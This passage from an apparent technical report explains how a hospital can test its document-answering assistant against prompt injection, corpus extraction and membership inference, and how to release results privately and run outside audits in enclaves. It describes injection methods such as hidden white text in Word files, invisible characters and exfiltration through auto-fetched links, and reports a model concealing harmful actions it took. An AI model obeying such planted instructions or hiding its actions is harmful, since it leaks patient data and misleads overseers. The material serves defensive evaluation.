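| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success rate of 2,679 attacks collected from all models | 2.5% | 45% |

The scenario counts exclude four that the organisers used in a trial round.

These rates may overstate the hospital's risk, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. They may also understate it, because an attack didn't count if the model revealed it in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but concealed it in only about half of those. Forwarding a patient's letter to a stranger does harm even if the hospital's assistant discloses it afterwards, so the hospital should count every forbidden action and report concealment separately.

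The models date from 2025 and most ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the rates don't predict how a newer generator would perform. When Dziemian and colleagues tried the 2,679 collected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, 16% worked, compared with 45% on its predecessor. General ability also predicts resistance poorly. Across the 13 models, those with better scores on a difficult science test tended to have slightly lower attack success rates, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance.

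Even with the right generator, an outside test measures the second factor only in part, because the surrounding passages can affect whether the model obeys a planted instruction. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added an instruction to the user's question, and it worked in 46% of cases on average when all the retrieved passages were genuine. When planted passages supported the instruction, the rate was 98%. An attacker who can alter the question is a different threat from one who can only send the hospital a document, but the result suggests that a generator may obey more or less often among the hospital's documents than among stand-in ones.

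Multiplying factors from separate tests can also mislead. Suppose the evaluator plants equal numbers of two kinds of document. The first kind is almost entirely instruction, so it ranks poorly, but the model often obeys it. The second kind is mostly a believable notice with the instruction near the end.

| Kind of document | Retrieved | Followed when in the input | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
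| Mostly instruction | 5% | 40% | 2.0% |
| Mostly believable notice | 55% | 8% | 4.4% |
| Average | 30% | 24% | 3.2% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 7.2%, more than double the true 3.2%. The 24% average weights both kinds of document equally, although the retriever mostly returns the kind the model rarely obeys. The evaluator has to multiply the factors for each kind before averaging the products.

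### Markers and matched controls

The evaluator doesn't need to plant anything dangerous. The document can ask for something harmless that the assistant would never do by itself, such as including a random string of letters and digits in its answer. The test of one document has four steps:

1. Write a realistic document of a kind that the hospital receives, such as a supplier's notice, on the topic of a test question.
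2. Make two versions. In one, an instruction tells the model to include the marker string in its answer. In the control, the same string appears in an ordinary sentence, for instance as a reference number.
3. Add one version to the copied index, ask the question, and replace it with the other version before asking again.
4. Run a script that searches both answers for the marker and checks the log to see whether the retriever returned the document.

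Each document gets its own marker, so the script can tell which one caused a result even if the assistant retrieves several.

| Marker in the answer with the instruction | Marker in the answer with the control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model followed the instruction |
| Yes | Yes | The model may only be quoting the document |
| No | Yes | The model ignored the instruction, or a filter removed the document |
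| No | No | The retriever missed the document, or the model used neither the instruction nor the reference number |

An assistant may quote the marker when it warns the nurse about a suspicious instruction. Wang and colleagues counted any response that contained the attacker's chosen answer as a successful attack, which would include a response that quoted the answer in order to reject it. To avoid this, the evaluator can split the marker into two halves and have the instruction ask for them joined together. A quotation of the instruction then contains the halves but not the whole marker. A weak model may fail to join the halves, so the evaluator should first check that the model can join them when the user asks.

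If the assistant can act as well as answer, the operator can add a dummy tool. The tool might appear to the model to send email, but it only writes a line to a log. The planted document contains an instruction to call the tool, and the script checks the log for that line. The control mentions the tool but contains no instructions.

The script also has to check every route by which data could leave. EchoLeak used a link that software fetched automatically, so searching the text of the answer that staff see might have missed the leak. To test this route, the planted document can ask for a link that contains the marker and points to a test server inside the perimeter. A request to that server shows that the software around the model would have passed data on. Files the assistant creates need the same check.

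Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, built a benchmark from similar pairs. It has 6,200 pages in the style of social media, and each page with an instruction has a counterpart without one. The benchmark's attack success rate covers all queries in the set Q:

ASR = (1/|Q|) × Σ I(q)

Here I(q) is 1 if the model followed an injected instruction when answering query q, and 0 if it didn't. Queries where the retriever missed the page count as 0, so the formula combines both factors.

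A detector that combined text patterns with a small classifier decided each I(q). Guo and Wei compared its decisions with human labels. It caught 498 of the 560 answers in which the model had obeyed (89%) and wrongly flagged 43 of the 840 in which it had not (5.1%). With that false positive rate, the measured attack success rate would be about 5% even for a system that never obeyed.

The benchmark's best-defended configuration scored 4.7%, which is low enough that detector errors could in principle explain all of it. They probably explain much less, because rates changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points when people rescored a sample. But a low rate is hard to measure with a detector that makes errors of this size. Random markers are better because they are practically impossible to match by chance.

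Marker tests have a weakness because their requests are harmless. A model might add a reference code to its answer but refuse to forward a patient's letter. A filter could make the opposite error, catching threatening language but missing a polite request. The test set should therefore include instructions that would do harm if the tools were real, such as one to forward a discharge letter with the dummy email tool. It should also include instructions that alter the advice. For example, a supplier's manual could ask the assistant to recommend an infusion pump that the evaluator has invented, so the script only has to search the answer for the pump's name.

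### Answer quality, false alarms and silent failures

An assistant that refuses every question has an attack success rate of zero, so the evaluator also has to report whether nurses still get correct answers, both in normal use and while a planted document is in the index.

Suppose the assistant never outputs a marker but abstains whenever it notices a planted instruction. It answers 85% of questions correctly with the control documents and 40% with the attack documents. It has resisted the instructions, but anyone who can email a shared mailbox could stop it answering questions on a topic of their choice. The 45-point drop in accuracy measures this weakness.

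Defences also reduce performance when there is no attack. Guo and Wei tested software that removes hidden text from web pages and unusual characters from all text. With the software running, the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points, and the typical response time rose by about 3%.

False alarms deserve a separate test in a hospital, because ordinary hospital documents are full of instructions. A protocol that says to stop the infusion and call a doctor looks much like an injected command. Guo and Wei include harmless imperatives of this sort in their benchmark to see whether a system confuses the two. The hospital can collect several hundred real passages with instructions and measure

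false alarm rate = (ordinary passages that the filter blocks) / (all ordinary passages tested)

A filter with a low false-positive rate can still block many harmless passages in a large index. If it wrongly blocks 0.5% of 2.2 million passages, staff lose access to 11,000 of them. If the index also contains 20 malicious passages and the filter catches 19, only about one in 580 blocked passages is malicious, and nobody will have time to review them all.

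The generator can make the same error even when the system has no filter. Guo and Wei's prompt includes a rule against following any instruction in the retrieved text. A model that applies this rule too broadly may not give a nurse the steps in a protocol. The evaluator should therefore ask questions whose correct answer is an instruction, and check that the assistant passes it on.

Some attacks produce neither a marker nor a refusal. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) planted documents containing invented disagreements between sources, so that the model would hedge. In one example of what they call a soft failure, a user asks about the origin of "Hotel California", and the model discusses the song at length without committing to an answer.

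The experiments used three question sets, limited to questions the system had answered properly before the attack. With one planted document per question, between 80% and 98% of answers became soft failures, depending on the model and the question set. At most 14% were open refusals. A model scored each answer on whether it resolved the question, how specific it was and how much information it contained.

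Common filters missed the planted documents. One filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and on one question set it separated malicious from genuine passages barely better than chance. Safety classifiers that detect refusals or harmful content flagged almost nothing in the answers. The main experiments used Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are small and old, so the rates may not apply to a current generator. The weakness could persist, though, because developers train models to be cautious when sources conflict.

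In a soft failure, the nurse would get a paragraph on how observation times vary between drugs, without the two-hour figure she needs. She would probably blame the documents. The hospital can detect this by asking questions with short, known answers. If the answer includes "two hours" with the control document but not with the attack document, and the assistant hasn't abstained, the script marks the answer for a person to read.

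### Fixed attack sets and adaptive testing

The simplest test set is a published list of attacks, but a defence can do well on one without being strong. Guo and Wei hid instructions in five ways and measured the attack success rate with each defence. Their results show that a defence's score depends heavily on which attacks the list contains.

| Where the instruction is hidden | No defence | Hidden text removed | Unusual characters removed | All defences |
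|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible text in a page | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text placed outside the visible screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

Removing hidden text looks effective if the test set contains only the first three kinds, but it does almost nothing against invisible characters. With all defences on, about half of the attacks that still succeeded used instructions in plain view, which no cleaning software would remove. A hospital that scans paper letters would also need other test cases, such as instructions in faint print.

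A fixed list also becomes easier to pass once defenders know it. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers adapted to defences with a reported attack success rate of 0% and defeated them.

The choice of attacks for a public list can also lower the result. After the competition, the organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen but on none of the closed models. They sensibly gave the more dangerous attacks only to developers and government institutes. An operator who tested one of those closed models with the 95 attacks would measure a success rate near zero, because the list excludes any attack that had worked on that model.

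The same effect appears more generally in the competition data. None of the collected attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. A list of attacks that beat weak models is therefore a poor measure of a strong model's resistance.

*Word uygulamasını kullananlara uyarı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, describes how the data scientist Håkon Måløy hid instructions for Copilot in Word files as white text on a white background. Copilot halved the figures in financial reports and copied the hidden instructions into new documents. Microsoft updated the editing feature and later moved it to GPT-5.5, but after each change Måløy reworded the instructions and the attack worked again. A tester who only replayed his original files might have concluded that the first fix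 was enough.

In *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), the EchoLeak researchers announced three more ways to extract data from Copilot with an email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the team used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts. One method sent data out through an image address that Bing fetched, another through links in files that Copilot created, and the third through code that Copilot ran. Microsoft fixed all three between September and November 2026, and the researchers knew of no affected customers.

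In adaptive testing, the attacker sees how the system responds and revises the document. The attacker can be a person or a language model. Because the assistant's answers may contain text from the corpus, whoever receives them has to be inside the perimeter, or else work on a stand-in corpus. The hospital could organise the test as follows:

1. List perhaps 20 goals, such as making the assistant output a marker, call the dummy email tool or recommend the invented pump.
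2. Give the attacker a fixed budget, such as 100 attempts per goal, and show it the assistant's response after each one.
3. Save the documents that succeeded and run each several times on questions that the attacker hasn't used.
4. Report the share of goals that the attacker reached within the budget, and the success rate of the saved documents on the new questions.

The third step is necessary because an attacker who tries 100 documents may succeed once by luck. In the competition, attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models worked again in at least half of the reruns, so luck explained some successes but not most.

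The number of attack attempts has to appear next to the result. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Twice as many attempts would probably have produced about twice as many successes.

Guo and Wei also compared fixed and adapted attacks, using 2,350 real web pages. Adapted attacks raised the success rate from 22.7% to 28.9% without defences and from 4.3% to 5.4% with all of them, a relative increase of about a quarter in both cases. But the adapted attacks were also prepared in advance, and Guo and Wei leave attackers with full knowledge of the prompt to future work. Someone who spends a week attacking one hospital's assistant could succeed considerably more often.

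### What a clean result can establish

Suppose the assistant resists all 300 attempts in a test. Its true attack success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 attempts the bound is 0.99%, so even if all of them fail, the true success rate could be almost 1%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

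A rate of 1% is not small if the attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Sending 100 emails to a shared mailbox costs an attacker almost nothing.

The two factors need separate bounds. If the retriever returned the planted document in only 90 of the 300 attempts, the model was tested on the planted instruction only 90 times, so the bound on the second factor is 3.3%. That bound applies to an attacker who can get a document into the top results every time. The 0.99% bound applies only to attackers whose documents rank as poorly as the evaluator's did.

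Attempts in a real test are rarely independent. An evaluator might reach 300 attempts by asking 30 questions about each of 10 planted documents. If the model either follows a given document's planted instruction every time or never does, the test has only 10 independent attempts, and the upper bound is 26%. Repeating the same question with the same document adds even less information, especially if the generator always outputs the most probable next word.

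Dependence has the opposite effect on the chance of at least one success. Claude Opus 4.5 faced an average of about 320 attempts per scenario in the competition, and 0.5% of them succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 80% of the scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 35% did. The 80% is approximate because participants didn't spread their effort evenly, but the gap suggests some scenarios were much harder than others. The figures in the table are therefore too high for an attacker who keeps trying at a difficult goal and too low for one who finds an easy goal.

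If the hospital has time for 300 attempts, it should write as many different documents as it can, ideally 300 with one question each. A language model inside the perimeter can draft them, but drafts from a single prompt tend to resemble one another. The evaluator should vary each document's topic and format, the kind of instruction planted in it, and where that instruction is hidden. The evaluator should also report how many distinct documents the retriever returned.

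## What released test results reveal about the documents

After testing, the hospital has scores for grounding and injection resistance, and the questions, answers and logs behind them. All of this material comes from confidential documents, and the hospital's board, its regulator and an outside auditor may each ask to see some of it. Suppose the hospital asked the assistant 500 questions, many of them written from the hospital's documents, and 450 answers passed.

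### From one score to a full transcript

| What the hospital releases | Example | What a reader could infer |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 450 of 500 answers passed | Almost nothing about any single document |
| Scores by department or topic | Drug errors on the children's ward: 0 of 3 passed | The corpus has reports of drug errors on that ward |
| Verdicts on each question | "What did the review of the March drug error recommend?": passed | The hospital reviewed a drug error in March and recommended something |
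| Redacted failures | "[Name] gave ten times the dose of [drug] on the night of the flood" | Anyone who worked that night knows who made the error |
| Full transcripts | The question, the answer and the five retrieved passages | Everything in those passages |

A score reveals more when the hospital publishes a second one. Suppose it deletes one patient's file, repeats the test and reports 447 passes. If nothing else has changed, a reader who knows about the deletion can infer that the file affected at least three answers.

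Injection test results depend on the hospital's real documents, even though the evaluator wrote the planted ones. If a planted notice about a rare disease does not rank in the top five, the corpus has at least five passages that the retriever ranks higher for that question. An outsider could use a series of such results to work out which subjects the hospital's documents cover.

### Copying out a corpus through questions

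Someone who can ask enough questions and read the answers can reconstruct much of a small corpus. In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) built five test systems, each with 1,000 documents and a small language model. Their program saw only the answers and knew neither the subject nor the size of the collection. It recovered 50% to 97% of each system's documents within 1,000 queries, and needed 208 to 997 queries to recover half.

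A document counted as recovered if its overlap with the extracted text, measured by shared words in the same order, was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some recovered copies may therefore have had large gaps.

Coşğun and colleagues then added a safety filter that checked both the model's input and its answers. On one system, the filter blocked 41% of the queries, but the program still recovered 50.7% of the documents in 2,000 queries, compared with 68.5% without the filter. On another system, the filter blocked only 1% of the queries.

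These queries told the model to repeat its passages, which an honest auditor wouldn't do. *Connect the Dots* (2026) describes a method that uses ordinary-looking questions instead. Across 16 combinations of document collection and language model, the retriever returned an average of 66.8% of the documents in response to 1,000 questions, counting only questions that the system didn't refuse. This figure doesn't measure how much of their text the system revealed.

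Coşğun and colleagues tried the same method on their own systems. It reached between 38% and 84% of the documents but closely reproduced at most 1% of them. The answers mostly paraphrased the documents. Paraphrasing would protect an author's wording much better than a patient's diagnosis, which is just as sensitive when reworded.

Ordinary-looking questions are also hard to block. In *Connect the Dots*, a detector based on a language model flagged only 1.07% of them. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six extraction methods and four defences on four collections, including medical conversations and company emails. A filter on incoming questions stopped most of the attacks but was ineffective against the one that avoided explicit requests to copy text.

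The strongest defence in that comparison discarded passages whose similarity to the question fell below a cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5 or higher, almost no method retrieved useful amounts of text, but the retriever also lost many passages that genuine users needed.

The hospital's corpus is much larger than these test collections. With five passages per question, 1,000 questions can expose at most 5,000 of its 2.2 million passages, or about 0.2%. But those passages could still describe thousands of patients, and an auditor with no limit on questions could expose more. An assistant that reads more passages per question also exposes more. On one collection in *Connect the Dots*, raising the number of retrieved documents from 5 to 20 increased the share reached within 1,000 questions from about 28% to over 60%.

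The hospital should therefore treat letting an auditor ask unlimited questions and see the answers as giving it access to the corpus. Even if the auditor does not intend to extract anything, the answers would remain in its files, where a security breach could expose them.

### Testing whether a document is present

A membership test determines whether a particular document is in the corpus. A journalist with a leaked incident report could use it to check whether the report is genuine. An employer with a copy of an employee's referral letter could find out whether the hospital received it.

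In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system's answers reveal which documents are in its index. They used three public collections, each with 1,000 documents in the index and 1,000 left out. For each document, they asked the system five questions and used a model to check whether the document supported any claim in each answer. They counted support as evidence that the document was in the index, and a refusal to answer as evidence that it was not.

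Across four language models, the test's AUROC for telling present documents from absent ones ranged from 0.757 to 0.991. At a cut-off where 1% of absent documents triggered a false alarm, the test identified 31% to 91% of the present ones.

Those rates are less useful to someone who tests many letters without reason to suspect any particular one. Suppose a person tests 10,000 letters, of which 100 are in the corpus. The test would correctly flag between 31 and 91 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 99 others, so most of the flags would be wrong. The test would be much more informative about a single letter that the person already had good reason to think was in the corpus.

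Membership tests may work even when the tester has only a paraphrase of the text. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026) found that this could happen in applications that retrieve examples to include in the model's input.

Membership tests closely resemble grounding tests. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), they work because a system gives better answers about documents it holds. The hospital relies on the same difference when it withholds a document to see whether the assistant abstains. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes natural-sounding questions that only the target document can answer, which would also make excellent grounding questions. An auditor who writes such questions and receives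 a verdict on each one learns which documents the hospital has, even without seeing an answer.

### Group sizes, review and question limits

The simplest protection is a minimum group size. The hospital could, for example, withhold the score for any group with fewer than 20 questions. It also has to prevent readers from working out a withheld score by subtraction. If it reports that the system passed 450 of 500 questions overall and 449 of 494 with one department excluded, a reader can calculate that the system passed one of that department's six questions. The hospital can avoid this by merging small departments before it calculates any scores.

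The minimum should apply to the number of source documents as well as the number of questions, because 20 questions about one incident report still cover only one incident. Even a large group's result can reveal individual verdicts if every answer in the group failed.

Someone authorized to read the corpus should check all tables, charts and comments, and compare them with earlier releases, before they leave the perimeter. A person can spot that "the night of the flood" identifies a nurse, but software that masks only names and places would miss this. However, a reviewer employed by the hospital could hold back an embarrassing result, so the hospital and the auditor should agree on the release rules before the test and record the reason for every refusal.

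Limiting the number of questions restricts large-scale extraction. With 500 questions and five passages each, an auditor who reads the answers can learn from at most 2,500 passages. The limit does little to prevent membership tests, since an auditor who asks five questions per document could still check 100 documents. The hospital can make targeted testing harder by also limiting how many questions can be about the same document.

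### Adding noise to a score

None of these rules limits what a reader can infer by combining a new release with other information. Differential privacy sets such a limit by adding randomness to results. NIST, the US standards institute, says it quantifies the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset.

A release is differentially private if any result would be almost as likely with a given document in the corpus as without it. Let D and D′ be two corpora that differ by one document, and let M be the procedure that produces the published result. For every set S of possible results, M must satisfy

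P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 2.7. A reader who thought it 50% likely that a document was present could be at most 73% sure after seeing the result. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the same reader could in principle become almost certain.

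To protect a count, the hospital can add a random number from a Laplace distribution, which produces small values often and large ones rarely. If one document can change the count by at most Δ, the noise needs a standard deviation of √2 × Δ/ε. For a count of 500 verdicts with ε = 1, this gives:

| Most verdicts one document can affect | Noise in verdicts (standard deviation) | Noise in percentage points |
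|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 28 | 5.7 |
| 125 | 177 | 35 |

At a pass rate of 90%, the hospital's score already has a sampling standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or 1.3 percentage points. The noise adds almost nothing to this error if one document can affect only one verdict. If one document can affect 20, the noise is about four times as large as the sampling error and shifts the published score by more than 12 points one time in twenty.

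The last row of the table is also plausible. At the Warsaw faculty, the academic calendar contained the answers to a quarter of the student questions that had a source page, and a quarter of 500 is 125.

The hospital also can't take Δ from its retrieval log. The guarantee has to cover any document that could be in the corpus, including one that the retriever would return for every question. Without an enforced limit, Δ could be as high as 500.

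*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) enforces a limit inside the retrieval system, but it protects the system's answers rather than a test score. Each document has its own privacy budget, which the system draws on only when it selects that document for a question, and it stops using the document once the budget runs out. In the main experiments, the system could use each document for only one question. With a total ε of 10, it answered 100 questions and usually did better than the same model without documents. Protecting each answer separately and adding up the budgets required an ε above 1,000 for similar quality.

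Wu and colleagues also ran a membership test with 30 questions per document on a collection of about 200,000 exchanges between patients and doctors. The AUROC was about 0.6 without protection and about 0.5, no better than guessing, with it. This is encouraging, but the test was weak even without protection, and the formal guarantee at ε = 10 permits much larger leaks. The method also doesn't directly solve the hospital's evaluation problem, because if documents disappear after one use, the hospital is no longer measuring the assistant that its nurses use.

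Each new release spends more of the budget. If the hospital publishes four quarterly scores at ε = 1, the guarantee for a document that was there all year weakens to ε = 4. To keep the total at 1, it has to divide the budget and add more noise to each score:

| Scores sharing a total ε of 1 | ε per score | Noise if one document affects 1 verdict | Noise if one document affects 20 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
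| 1 | 1 | 0.28 points | 5.7 points |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.1 points | 23 points |
| 12 | 0.083 | 3.4 points | 68 points |

With monthly scores, the noise exceeds the sampling error even in the better case. The hospital should also draw the noise for each count once and give everyone the same number. If it added fresh noise for each request, a reader could average the results and recover the true figure.

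The hospital can publish ten departmental counts for the same ε as a single total if each document affects only one verdict and each verdict belongs to one department. Each count still has noise of 1.4 verdicts, but a department has only 50 questions instead of 500, so the noise is 2.8 percentage points. If a document can affect 20 verdicts, the noise rises to 57 points, which makes the breakdown useless.

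These calculations give a guarantee for each document, but the hospital's main duty is to its patients. If the noise is set for one document, a patient with 30 letters in the corpus has a guarantee of only 30ε. To protect each patient at ε = 1, the hospital would have to set Δ to the largest number of verdicts that any one patient's documents can together affect.

A claim that a score is "differentially private" means little without ε, the unit it protects and the number of releases it covers. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody can re-identify a person in the data. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's guidance on assessing such claims.

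### Who receives which results

Every protection that hides individual documents also hides the reasons for failure. An outsider who sees only a 90% pass rate can't tell whether the 50 failures came from poor scans, a weak retriever or a generator that ignores exceptions. If the hospital blames the scans and buys a better scanner, nobody outside can check whether the scans were the cause.

A stable aggregate score can also hide a measurement error. Munin's incomplete search log, for example, produced the same misleading result in three runs, so an outsider who saw only the scores would have had little reason to doubt them. Finding the error required checking which passages the judge had received.

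The hospital can reduce this problem by giving different readers different levels of detail:

| Reader | What the reader receives | What the reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Overall scores with noise, the number of questions and the value of ε | Whether the reported scores meet the hospital's stated targets |
| Auditor | Counts of failures by coded type, under a confidentiality agreement | Whether the planned repairs address the most common failures |
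| Cleared staff inside the perimeter | Transcripts, passages and retrieval logs | Whether each failure has the right code |

For the 50 failures, the auditor might receive these counts:

| Code | Meaning | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| R | The retriever missed the relevant passage | 22 |
| G | The generator made a claim that the passages didn't support | 13 |
| W | The answer followed a withdrawn document | 9 |
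| A | The assistant abstained although it had the answer | 6 |

The auditor can see from these counts that replacing the generator would not fix the largest group of failures. The hospital should send only the totals, because a code attached to a question would reveal more than a verdict does. The auditor must not publish the exact counts, since a reader could use them to remove the noise from the public score.

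The codes are still the hospital's own account of what went wrong. To test them, the auditor can choose 20 of the failures by number, without seeing the questions. A second cleared person then codes those failures without knowing the first codes, and the hospital releases only the number of matches. But if both people work for the hospital, they may share its reasons for preferring one explanation. The auditor could instead supply the software that assigns the codes and run it in an enclave that releases only aggregates, but still could not read the failures.

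## Running an outside auditor's tests where the documents are

An auditor who receives only the hospital's totals has to rely on the hospital's account of how it produced them. The auditor can reduce that reliance by taking part in the test. Four arrangements allow this without the hospital handing over its documents. In each, the test uses the hospital's assistant and documents.

| Arrangement | What the auditor supplies | Who can read the passages | Who can read the tests | What leaves the perimeter |
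|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Questions | The hospital, and the auditor where an answer quotes them | Both | Every answer |
| Cleared auditor on site | People, questions, planted documents | Both | Both | A report that the hospital has checked |
| Code that the hospital runs | A package of tests and scoring software | The hospital | Both | Scores that the hospital approves |
| Enclave | Encrypted tests and readable scoring software | The hospital | The auditor | Scores in an agreed format |

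### Query access

The hospital gives the auditor an account with a nurse's access rights on a copy of the assistant. The auditor sends questions from its own office, receives the answers, and scores them with its own staff and software. This is the easiest arrangement to set up because neither side has to install anything.

Without the retrieved passages, the auditor can't measure whether they support the system's answers. It can still check answers against facts it knows from elsewhere and ask about notices that don't exist. If the hospital agrees, the auditor can also email a harmless marker instruction to a mailbox that feeds the copy. But if the marker never appears, the auditor can't tell whether the retriever failed to return the email or the generator didn't follow the instruction.

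Both sides also disclose what they want to protect. The answers contain corpus text, so the hospital has to limit the number of questions. The hospital's logs record the questions, so it could tune the assistant to them before the next round. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in evaluations of commercial models, where the developer receives the evaluator's prompts in plain text. A contract that forbids logging helps only if the evaluator trusts the developer to keep to it. The hospital could also connect the auditor's account to a better configuration than the one nurses use, and the auditor probably wouldn't notice.

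### A cleared auditor on the hospital's premises

An auditor can learn much more by sending people to the hospital:

1. The hospital vets a few named auditors, who sign confidentiality terms and so join the perimeter.
2. It gives them a machine without an outside connection, a full copy of the assistant, and the logs.
3. They run their questions, plant and withhold documents, read the passages behind each failure, and label claims to check the judge.
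4. They write their report on site, and a member of the hospital's staff checks it for confidential details before it leaves.

Visitors with this access can find faults that scores alone would not show, such as an incomplete search log or an answer that fails to account for an exception in a protocol.

The disadvantages are that a few visitors can read only a small sample and will remember some of what they read. Their tests run on the hospital's machine, which could record the tests. Anyone who wasn't there, such as a regulator, has to take the visitors' word for what they found.

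The hospital may also prefer auditors it already knows. Trask and colleagues observe that AI developers tend to give copies of their most advanced models only to evaluators with close ties to them, such as their own employees.

### Code that the hospital runs

Medical researchers already send test software to hospitals through MedPerf, an open platform for evaluating AI models on patient data that stays where it is. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe how a test works:

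1. A committee, which may include clinicians and regulators, defines the task and supplies software to prepare the data and score the results.
2. Each hospital prepares and labels its own data, then registers the dataset. It can agree to upload summary statistics, but it uploads no patient data.
3. Developers package their models in a standard format.
4. The hospital downloads a model, checks it and runs it on the local data. The run needs no network connection.
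5. The scoring software compares the model's output with the labels and writes a results file. The hospital uploads the file only if it approves the contents.

In a competition on outlining brain tumours in scans, researchers used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. By August 2024, 51 institutions had joined a second study, according to MLCommons, the non-profit that created MedPerf. Testing at many sites is useful because results vary between them. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that one model was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% accurate at another.

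The hospital could use the same method to test its assistant. In MedPerf, an outsider supplies the model and the hospital supplies the data. Here, the hospital would operate everything under test, and the auditor would supply a package of questions, planted documents, a judge and a scoring script. The hospital would run the package alongside a copy of the assistant, with the network switched off, and read the results file before releasing it.

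This protects the corpus well but does little to protect the auditor's tests. Hospital staff can open the package and read the questions. They can also run it ten times and upload the best result, or upload nothing. A hospital in MedPerf has little reason to do this because the models usually belong to someone else, but here it would be testing its own system. The auditor can send the package on the morning of the test and publicly record any failure to return a result, but it can't rule out practice runs.

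Karargyris and colleagues say that agreements to transfer or use hospital data often take several months. MedPerf offers standard terms instead, which is possible because the technical safeguards are the same for every participant. An auditor who tests several hospitals could also use standard terms.

### How enclaves and attestation work

An enclave lets two parties run a program on their combined data without showing each other that data. Trask and colleagues explain the idea with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a public program that takes two balances, outputs the name of the richer person and deletes everything. One starts the program in an enclave, both check that it is the right program, and each sends in a balance.

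When an enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory. The machine's owner can switch the enclave off but can't read its contents by copying the memory.

Each party also needs to know which program is running before it sends anything. This is the purpose of attestation, which relies on hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different hash. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into every chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The auditor then proceeds as follows:

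1. It sends the enclave a new random number.
2. The processor hashes each layer of software as it loads, signs the hashes together with the random number, and returns the signed report.
3. The auditor checks that the signature is genuine, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the hashes match the software it expects.
4. If everything matches, the auditor encrypts its tests so that only this enclave can decrypt them, and sends them in.

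The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report. The hospital runs the same checks before it sends the corpus.

To know which hashes to expect, the parties need the program's source code and a way to compile it that always produces an identical file. Without these, a matching hash shows only that the program hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, not what the program does.

Both parties still have to trust the chip manufacturer and anyone who can physically reach the machine. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves by placing a device between the processor and its memory. An attacker could use some of these keys to run AI software without protection while appearing to run it in an enclave.

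The machine's location therefore matters. If it is in the hospital's server room, the hospital could in principle read the auditor's tests or forge a report. If it is at a cloud provider, neither the hospital nor the auditor has physical access to the hardware, but the encrypted corpus has to leave the building. The hospital must decide whether it trusts the provider's physical security enough to count the enclave as part of its perimeter.

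### The cost of an attested audit

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype to test a developer's secret model with an auditor's secret benchmark. Their protocol has three steps:

1. If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer loads it into one that compresses it. The enclave signs a statement that the smaller model came from the original.
2. The developer and the auditor send the model and the tests, both encrypted, to a new enclave. It runs the tests and produces one overall result, with a signed statement that contains the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. A public log stores the statement.
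3. When people later use the model in an enclave, the software checks that its hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audit result.

The third step would help the hospital by connecting the audit to the software nurses use, although the hospital's documents would still change.

The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters in Amazon's cloud. Schnabl and colleagues compared it with ordinary machines, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks:

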